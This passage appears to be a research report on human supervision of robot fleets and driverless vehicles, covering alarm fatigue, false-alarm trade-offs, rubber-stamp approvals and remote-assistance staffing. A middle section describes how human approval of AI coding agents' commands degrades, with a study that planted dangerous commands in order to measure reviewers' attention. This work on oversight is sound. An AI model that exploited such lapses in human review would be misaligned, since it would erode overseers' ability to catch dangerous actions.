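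After the session, participants replayed their glances in the software and explained them. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had made them "fake remember". Eye tracking is therefore better evidence of where a supervisor looked than of why they looked there.

### Attention cues and adaptive automation

In the Coventry control room, the border of a car's video turned amber when the car had stood still for ten seconds. Participants had learned that this meant the stop was probably temporary. To test this visual cue, Bogg and Birrell left it out of the last event for one car in each trial, expecting participants to miss more cars that needed help.

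Instead, people stepped in more often without the cue, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The cue had apparently reassured them that the car had detected that it was stopped. The cue was always missing from the last event, so participants' experience earlier in the trial may also have contributed to the difference.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should confirm when everything is going as expected and show nothing when it is unsure. That could work with five video feeds on one screen. With 40 robots, a missing message would be easy to overlook, and it could mean that the robot had lost its connection. A warehouse robot should therefore send an explicit message when it is unsure. However, Coventry University reports that too many messages distracted operators, although they found clear and timely information helpful.

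Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the operator's state. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft while wearing sensors. Overall performance improved when software estimated their workload and adjusted the level of autonomy or the way the system interacted with them.

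When a warehouse supervisor is overloaded, such a system could let robots retry jammed totes by themselves, while the rules for safety-critical actions stay fixed. During quiet periods, it could send the supervisor a few of the logged cases that need checking anyway. This might also keep the supervisor alert, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Two supervisors sharing a fleet

A second supervisor reduces the load on the first, but may also make both less watchful. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested the effect on workload with 48 novices, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. The novices searched simulated buildings for explosives, using either six bomb-detecting robots or those six plus eight mine-clearing robots. Partners saw the same map, could message each other, and could direct any robot.

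With both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42 per cent more of the secondary questions than people working alone. They rated their mental activity 36 per cent lower and their time pressure 27 per cent lower. Here, both the questionnaire ratings and the secondary task results indicated that sharing the fleet freed some mental capacity.

However, pairs cleared only slightly more mines than people working alone, averaging about 31 in 20 minutes compared with 28. Whetten and colleagues think the task itself limited the pairs' advantage, because most of the mines lay near building entrances and the rest were harder to find. A second supervisor may likewise add little to a warehouse's output except during bursts of requests.

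Pairs in which one person took charge of the mine-clearing robots tended to find more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. This correlation is based on only eight pairs. Nobody told them to divide the work, so the more capable pairs may have organised themselves better. The researchers measured specialisation as the difference in how many mine-clearing robots each partner controlled. That difference can also grow when a pair uses more of those robots, which would itself help them find more mines.

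The experiment did not test whether people watch less carefully when they assume a partner is watching. Whetten and colleagues mention "social loafing", the tendency to put in less effort in a group, as a known cause of lost productivity, but their participants had plenty to do and earned points for doing it. It would be better to test this by having operators watch a quiet fleet for a rare fault.

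Suppose one supervisor notices 80 per cent of stalled robots. Two equally careful supervisors who miss robots independently would together notice 96 per cent, since both would miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If each relaxed and noticed only 55 per cent, the pair would notice about 80 per cent, no better than one careful supervisor. They would notice fewer if the same events distracted them both. A site can reduce this risk by assigning every request and every area to a named person, and passing a request to the other supervisor if that person doesn't respond.

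### Field trials with 4 and 100 robots

Adams and colleagues report trials held in November 2021, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. One commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed drones and ground robots that searched buildings and responded to simulated threats. During the main shifts for which workload was recorded, the commander had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and between 30 and 125 virtual ones.

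The commander could send a group of vehicles to inspect a building with a single command, rather than handling them one by one. Software then chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. Drones returned by themselves when their batteries ran low. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

Software estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, using data from body sensors and a noise meter. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent indicated overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes.

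The workload figure is less certain than that answer. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a computer model of a different task. Visual workload may be the most important component for someone who spends hours looking at a virtual town. The noise meter also kept failing, and only about a fifth of the readings from the five shifts with valid data were good. The researchers replaced the rest with random values based on the good ones.

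Both commanders had helped develop the system. They also had a crew that changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and relayed radio messages. The trials therefore show that an expert with support can direct about 100 robots through group commands, but not that one person could answer separate requests from 100 robots while managing a team of pickers.

A team in another DARPA competition chose a much smaller fleet. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe how their team came third in a contest to search tunnels, caves and an underground station. The rules allowed one supervisor, and the team sent in only four robots so that this person could follow the data from all of them and deal with problems properly.

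During the 60-minute final, the supervisor took over a robot five times after launch, for 217 seconds on average and 18 minutes in total. In the longest intervention, the supervisor steered one robot for almost ten minutes through fog that its software couldn't handle, while the other robots carried on alone. The steered robot then reported six objects that scored points. The supervisor also watched video and scored five objects that the detection software had missed.

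With more robots, the supervisor might have covered more ground but missed some of those objects. Biggie and colleagues never tested a larger fleet in the final, so their choice of four robots was a judgement rather than a measured limit. Their supervisor helped by closely checking what individual robots saw, whereas the commander of the 100 vehicles worked mainly with groups.

### Why "how many robots?" has no single answer

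The number of robots is a poor measure of an operator's workload. The table lists estimates of how many faults or requests each fleet would produce in an hour.

| Fleet | Robots | The person's job | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahiya and colleagues | 4 | Notice and report faults | About 140 |
| Dahiya and colleagues | 9 | Notice and report faults | About 320 |
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 5 | Notice stuck cars and call a driver | About 30 |
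| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 9 | Notice stuck cars and call a driver | About 54 |
| Biggie and colleagues | 4 | Steer robots, check finds and watch video | 5 takeovers |
| Warehouse example | 40 | Answer requests | About 58 |

The 40 warehouse robots would send about as many requests as there were possible calls for help from nine cars in Coventry. Four of the robots in the interruption experiment produced more than twice as many events. The underground supervisor had the fewest events, but they took up 30 per cent of the hour.

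The consequences of delay also matter. A robot waiting in an empty aisle loses only time, but a car stopped on a level crossing needs help within seconds. Some robots can also hinder one another, so a mistake with one affects the rest. ASSURE modelled independent and interdependent robots separately, with up to 100 delivery drones on independent trips and up to 11 drones working together to light controlled fires along a ridge.

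ASSURE's experiments on these cases were computer simulations that used a model in place of a human supervisor. The project had planned a simulation with real people but dropped it. Researchers can use the models to help decide which situations to test, but not to confirm that a person could supervise 100 drones.

Companies are nevertheless planning for large numbers of vehicles per operator, with more than 30 in some commercial models, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation for automated vehicles. The Coventry results don't rule this out, because those participants watched every car continuously instead of waiting for requests.

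### What short sessions with novices cannot show

Most of the people in these experiments had never supervised robots. Whetten and colleagues' participants were aged 19 to 27, and the Coventry participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring. ASSURE found that participants in drone experiments generally had no pilot's certificate or related experience, and that no researchers had tested supervisors in real flights resembling the planned services.

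An experiment lasting an hour can't measure how months on the job change a supervisor's performance. Professionals could do better than the participants. For example, a warehouse supervisor who has learned that robots always slow down beside a certain loading door can dismiss that alert in seconds. Professionals could also do worse, because months without an accident may teach them to approve requests without looking.

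Volunteers also know that something is about to go wrong. In the interruption experiment, each robot was faulty almost 30 per cent of the time, so with nine robots there were usually two or three faults to find. A supervisor on a working site may see no dangerous event for weeks. Mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, but a real supervisor may call for help early to avoid blame, or hesitate because stopping the line is expensive.

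The Army trials provide limited evidence on longer work. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and single shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. The commander rated workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes. In two morning shifts of three hours or more, the average ratings were about 37 out of 100 for workload and 52 for fatigue.

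## Evidence on false alarms and alarm fatigue

When dangerous events are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is accurate.

Suppose the warehouse robots take 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,990. On average it raises 9.5 real alerts and 199.8 false ones, about 209 in all. The share that are real is:

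$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9990} = \frac{9.5}{209.3} \approx 4.5\%$$

At 40 seconds each, the alerts take 2 hours 20 minutes of the shift, so the supervisor has time to answer them. The problem is that 21 out of every 22 are false alarms.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangerous actions. The table is based on the assumption that the monitor's scores for safe and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

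| Safe actions flagged | Alerts per shift | Alerts that are real | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 42% | 2.7 |
| 0.01% | 6 | 83% | 5.1 |

The best row depends on how reliably the supervisor handles alerts. With 17 alerts a shift, a supervisor who handled all of them correctly would stop 7.3 dangerous actions. With 209 alerts, the supervisor would have to handle at least 77 per cent of the real ones correctly to stop as many.

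### How people respond to unreliable alarms

After many false alarms, people start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Few people ignore every alarm, though. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly half the alarms if half were real. The other 10 per cent answered all or none.

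Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real. If 30 per cent are real, responding to a random 30 per cent gives the right decision 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while ignoring them all gives it 70 per cent. In the warehouse, a supervisor who responded to a random 4.5 per cent of alerts, to match the share that were real, would act on about one of the 19 real alerts in two shifts. Ignoring every alert would be worse, because missing a danger does far more harm than making a needless check.

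In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. A red light warned of a faulty container, and participants decided whether to send it for rework while also ordering supplies. Depending on the group, between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were real.

In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was real. By the second half, those for whom 10 per cent of alarms were real acted on about 16 per cent of their alarms, while those for whom at least 70 per cent were real acted on nearly all. Among the 35 people for whom half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of their alarms.

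In the second experiment, participants could check a container by opening an image that always gave the right answer, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even people whose alarms were 90 per cent false checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98 per cent. In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time for a check made little difference. In the fourth, adding another task brought part of the effect back, and three of the 12 people with the least reliable alarms again ignored more than 90 per cent of them.

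These results support sending a picture with every request and keeping the supervisor's workload moderate. A warehouse picture is a weaker check, though, because it may not show clear liquid. Checking also took time from the other task. In the groups with less reliable alarms, people who could check completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 for people who could not.

### False alarms compared with misses

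False alarms and misses affect people differently. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steady a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of the 80 trials. All 32 errors were false alarms in one of these last two groups and misses in the other.

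People used to false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real one, longer than the 0.9 seconds that people with no alarm took to notice the same failures. People used to an alarm that missed failures responded in 0.4 seconds when it sounded, but they trusted its silence less. They kept looking at the gauge, and their steering suffered.

False alarms also made steering worse during silent periods, which suggests that they weakened trust in silence too. But Manzey and colleagues found that participants trusted the green light as long as it was right at least 86 per cent of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. It is therefore unclear whether false alarms weaken people's trust in a system when it signals no problem.

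In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed red or green after each trial, so participants learned about every miss. But a warehouse supervisor may never learn that a robot drove through detergent, and may keep assuming the floor is clear whenever the monitor raises no alarm, even if it often misses spills. An engineer who judges the monitor by the supervisor's complaints will hear mostly about false alarms, and will probably set too strict a threshold for raising an alarm.

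### False alarms that make sense

People respond better to unneeded alarms if they can see what caused them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. One group had an accurate collision warning and one had none. The other two groups received 17 warnings each, five of which signalled real danger. In one of these groups, the 12 unneeded warnings coincided with something visible, such as a parking car adjusting its position, while in the other they seemed to come at random.

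Drivers braked after 82 per cent of the understandable warnings and 35 per cent of the random ones. The visible event probably explains part of that gap, but drivers used to understandable warnings also braked more often than any other group in later situations that required action. In those situations, drivers used to random warnings slowed down less and swerved more. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 with understandable warnings, 3.3 with accurate ones and 2.5 with random ones.

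However, the groups did not differ significantly in a final emergency that developed very quickly, and collisions were too rare to show whether any warning prevented them. In the warehouse, an unneeded alert makes sense when a picker leaned into a robot's path and then stepped back, but one caused by a badly placed mirror has to be explained first.

Field evidence from air traffic control also contradicts a simple cry-wolf account. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts that aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false, but controllers at sites with more false alerts were no slower to answer real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded. This result may not apply to warehouses, because controllers watch the traffic anyway,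 whereas a warehouse supervisor may first learn of a problem from the robot's request.

Not responding to an alert can also be correct. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that, between airports, 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. A warehouse should judge its alerts by what the technician found rather than by whether the supervisor responded, since the supervisor may have been wrong.

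### Rare dangers in pictures

Even a supervisor who opens every picture may miss a danger that rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long a person has been watching, this effect depends on how often the target appears.

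Real dangers would make up 4.5 per cent of the warehouse alerts, which is closer to the rare condition. If the supervisor opened all 209 pictures and missed 20 per cent of the real dangers in them, the monitor and supervisor together would catch 7.6 of the 10 dangerous actions. That is barely more than the 7.3 caught with the stricter threshold, which produces 17 alerts.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

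Researchers have counted alarms more thoroughly in hospitals than in any robot fleet. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages. The audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about eight an hour.

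Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8 per cent were false. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of these alarms, because the heart signal was weak in most of the recording channels. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the default limit of 130. That patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days, and nobody adjusted the limit.

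Many accurate alarms also needed no action. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms need action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites estimates that between 72 and 99 per cent need none.

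These counts measure the burden on nurses, not how well they responded. The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual incidents. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

The false-alarm share does not apply to robots, which have different sensors and can stop themselves while a person decides. However, a few robots probably produce a large share of the alarms in a fleet too. One robot with a dirty lens could produce nearly half of the alerts, so a site should count alerts per robot before changing the threshold for the whole fleet.

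### Alarm floods in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, which engineers call an alarm flood. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994.

Two documents set the usual limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, describes a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

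The limits come mainly from engineers' experience and surveys of control rooms. They are reasonable for planning, but experiments have not shown that operators start making mistakes at these limits.

The warehouse monitor's 209 alerts a shift is 26 an hour, more than twice ISA's upper figure. By the queue calculations, a supervisor could handle about 63 requests an hour. The two limits differ because a plant alarm may require the operator to diagnose a fault affecting several pieces of equipment, while a robot's request is often a choice that takes 40 seconds. A warehouse could reasonably apply the ISA figures to alerts about danger and the queue limit to all requests combined.

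Infrequent alarms can also lack credibility. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined a West African air traffic system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false.

### When approval becomes routine

Approval requests differ from alarms in that the easiest response lets the robot go ahead, so a supervisor who has stopped reading requests will also approve the dangerous ones.

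The largest recent measurements come from AI agents that write software and ask a person for approval before running certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97 per cent of these requests. They rejected 39 per cent of the requests to approve a whole plan. Users were evidently able to object, but a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

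A high approval rate does not prove inattention. Suppose a supervisor receives 1,000 requests, of which 30 are unsafe. A perfect supervisor approves the other 970. A supervisor who approves 97 per cent at random also approves about 970, including about 29 of the 30 unsafe ones. Telling the two apart requires checking what happened to the unsafe requests.

Anthropic ran such a check with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers stopped the command. The figure was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

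Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked faster, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, 17 per cent early in a session is very low, and fatigue from earlier requests can hardly explain all of it.

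Other studies suggest why people approve without looking. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The study covered only reported problems, so it can't show how often unread approvals cause harm.

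A warehouse supervisor approving the fiftieth detour of the day is in much the same position as those testers, though with more reason to look because a person may get hurt. The log should record whether the supervisor opened the picture, and the site should check a sample of approvals against what the robot encountered in the aisle.

### Better evidence in each request

Showing the reviewer more evidence has both measured benefits and drawbacks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an AI agent, half of which were unsafe. Some requests looked harmless alone but completed something the user had forbidden. For example, an agent requested permission to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from data that was not supposed to leave the company. Similarly, a warehouse robot's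 detour could look safe until the supervisor sees that two other robots already block the remaining exit.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Action, user's rules and full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

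Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could have been due to chance. Participants rated both fuller displays as much more demanding than the short description.

If the extra 17 seconds lengthened every warehouse request from 40 seconds to 57, the supervisor's utilisation in the queue model would rise from 64 to 86 per cent, and the average wait from one minute to three and a half. The fullest display should therefore go to requests in the safety-critical classes, while requests about jammed totes can have a short one. Hossain and colleagues used far more unsafe requests than a warehouse would see, so their error rates could be too low for a setting where dangers are rare.

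### Removing, grading and grouping alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that need no action. Suppose 8,000 of the robots' 10,000 actions take place behind a fence with nobody inside, so they cannot injure anyone. If the monitor sends no injury alerts from that area, it raises 49 alerts a shift instead of 209, and 19 per cent of those 49 are real. It misses no additional dangers, provided the fence works.

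The benefit of removing alerts depends on which ones are removed. Drew and colleagues found 4,361 audible alarms for a rhythm that needs no treatment, but silencing them all would have removed only about 1 per cent of all audible alarms. Changing the limits for individual patients could remove more. However, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not do this because they are busy and already suffer from alarm fatigue. A warehouse should give the job of adjusting alert limits to an engineer instead of adding it to the supervisor's shift.

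Anthropic replaced most of its requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so even with their review the total would have been below 90 per cent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's similar argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. For robots, a check that misses 11 per cent of dangers could reduce requests about totes, but could not replace the protective stop.

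Graded alerts show the supervisor how likely a danger is. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which such alerts significantly improved decisions when people had no other way to check. In the warehouse, the monitor could mark the 17 highest-scoring alerts as urgent, and 42 per cent of those would be real. About two of the other 192 would be real, roughly one in 87. A supervisor would soon learn to ignore that group, so the robots should respond to those alerts themselves by slowing down or taking a second picture.

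Grouping would turn 20 requests caused by one wireless fault into a single message. Drew and colleagues recommend a similar change for a persistent irregular heartbeat, with an alarm only when it starts and when it stops, but they did not test this. But with grouped requests, one "continue" could restart a robot that has a picker standing beside it. The supervisor should be able to acknowledge the fault once, while each robot still checks its own surroundings before it moves.

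### Planted tests and rotation

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices them. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can measure attention, but not that they improve it. They might improve it by making supervisors see dangers more often. Ten planted cases a shift would raise the share of warehouse alerts that show a danger from 4.5 to 9 per cent. The software must ensure that a wrong answer to a planted case never moves a robot, and the site should vary the pictures so that supervisors don't learn to recognise them.

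The same paper proposes rotating people between tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey did not test breaks or changes of task within a shift, which might work better. But even if fatigue caused the entire decline among Anthropic's testers and a break reversed all of it, they would still have stopped only about one dangerous command in six.

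## How remote assistance works in deployed fleets

Driverless taxis and trucks are the best-documented fleets in which machines refer decisions to people every day. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which run or develop other driverless vehicles. All seven had replied by the end of March. Their letters are the fullest public account of remote assistance, but the figures are the companies' own, and outsiders have checked few of them.

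The people who assist the vehicles, usually called agents, respond when a vehicle asks for help, as an Aurora truck might at an unusual road closure. They do not normally watch the vehicles drive. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the agent's role to that of a dispatcher advising a human truck driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents answer one vehicle's question and then move on to another's.

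### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter describes a typical case. A car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls and stops because it is unsure what to do. It sends an agent a proposed plan and information about the scene. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a temporary blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays put if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

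At Waymo, each request goes to a free agent with the right training. Some only involve checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a common pool. Tesla's software also assigns requests, and its agents can't connect to a car at will.

Waymo's cars may request help from a remote agent before they are stuck, and even when they could confidently continue. A car keeps driving and making decisions while it waits, which resembles the warehouse robots' "ask while working" response. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

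Requesting help early reduces delays, but it makes the number of requests a poor measure of how much help the cars need. A request that the car withdraws after two seconds may take none of an agent's time, or it may interrupt one who has just started studying the picture. Waymo didn't say how many requests agents open before the cars withdraw them, or how often the cars' own answers are wrong.

The final check protects against advice that has gone out of date. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The check is weaker when the car has misunderstood the scene, because the same software that was unsure at the start also has to judge the advice. All seven companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions that claim, citing a federal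 finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

### The boundary with remote driving

Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), anyone who performs part of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking, is legally a remote driver and not a remote assistant.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that described letting staff drive its vehicles remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla says an agent can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less and can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour, but elsewhere in the letter it says the car must be stationary before direct control can begin. Agents can also nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination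 or restart its systems.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and, when it wrote to the senator, had never used it outside training. Both the nudge and the creep are close to remote driving because the agent determines a particular movement, even though the software may still carry it out.

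A speed limit makes remote driving less sensitive to delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels four metres at 30 miles per hour and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour. Even 1.3 metres is far enough to hit someone standing beside the bumper, so the car's own emergency braking has to keep working.

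### What 70 agents can do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, close to the one supervisor for 40 robots in the warehouse example. Each week, the vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

These figures rule out routine remote driving. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. To drive every mile remotely, each person on duty would have had to average about 340 miles per hour.

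The same figures put an upper limit on the average amount of help per ride. The 11,760 hours come to about 106 seconds per ride, or 74 seconds at 70 per cent utilisation. An average of 74 seconds could mean two short questions on every ride, or a ten-minute problem on one ride in eight. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues from the staffing figure that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. That is probably true if each moment of driving counts as a situation, but the figure doesn't show how many rides could have finished without help.

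The fleet has grown since then. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), published in October, describes a planned five-fold expansion by the end of 2027, which implies a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles at the time. With 70 agents, that would be one for every 57 vehicles. At the February ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per mile because, it says, software improvements have materially reduced the rate of requests.

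### Why the ratio says little without the request rate

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is reasonable, but the number is still essential for judging the agents' workload.

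Suppose each agent covers 43 active vehicles and spends 30 seconds on a request. The agent is busy 18 per cent of the time if each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and 72 per cent of the time if each sends two an hour. At three an hour, the agent can't keep up. The ratio of vehicles to agents is 43 to 1 in all three cases. A company could also raise its ratio by letting vehicles wait longer for an answer, or by programming them to request help less often in situations they handle badly.

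To check whether a fleet has enough agents, an outsider would need to know how many requests reach a person in the busiest hour, how long each takes, and how many vehicles are on the road. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, so it has at least part of this information. A weekly average would be less useful because it hides bursts of requests.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

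The fall in the share of requests that concerned obstacles doesn't show how the total number of requests changed. Of every 100 requests in 2022, about 90 concerned obstacles. If the cars still made the other 10 over the same distance, the total would now be about 10.6, a drop of 89 per cent. But if obstacle requests had stayed at 90, the total would have risen to 1,500. Motional's explanation makes the first case much more likely, though only the number of requests per mile could confirm it.

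The remaining requests may also be harder. An agent can deal with a parked van fairly quickly but may take longer to interpret a police officer's hand signals. If the easy requests disappear first, the average time per request rises, and a company that cuts staff in proportion to the number of requests will have too few people.

### Delays

After a vehicle asks for help, it waits for the request to reach the control centre, for an agent to become free, for the agent to understand the scene and choose an answer, and for the answer to travel back. Most of the figures the companies released cover only the travel time, or latency.

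| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst latency |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

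Markey's office argues that these differences expose serious risks, because every millisecond may count when a vehicle is in danger. That argument applies best to remote driving. In remote assistance, the connection to the Philippines adds a tenth of a second compared with Waymo's US centres, which is much less than the time an agent takes to think. A car moving at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres during that added delay, and 134 metres if the agent takes ten seconds to think.

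Latency still matters if the agent sees an outdated image and the vehicle fails to detect what has changed. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

The more useful measure is the time from the vehicle's request to the agent's answer. Waymo wrote that the average, including latency and the agent's response, is "a matter of seconds", but gave no exact figure or worst case. An average of ten seconds could still include an occasional wait of several minutes, and long waits matter most when a vehicle is blocking a junction.

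All of the companies claim that their vehicles can reach a safe state without an answer from a remote assistant, but the manoeuvre depends on the road. Motional's cars usually request help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. An Aurora truck on a freeway can't just stop in its lane, so its fallback is to pull off. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can find and reach a safe place without the help it has just requested.

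### Shifts, breaks and performance checks

The companies' working patterns differ considerably.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, by day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
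| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Agents can log out when tired |
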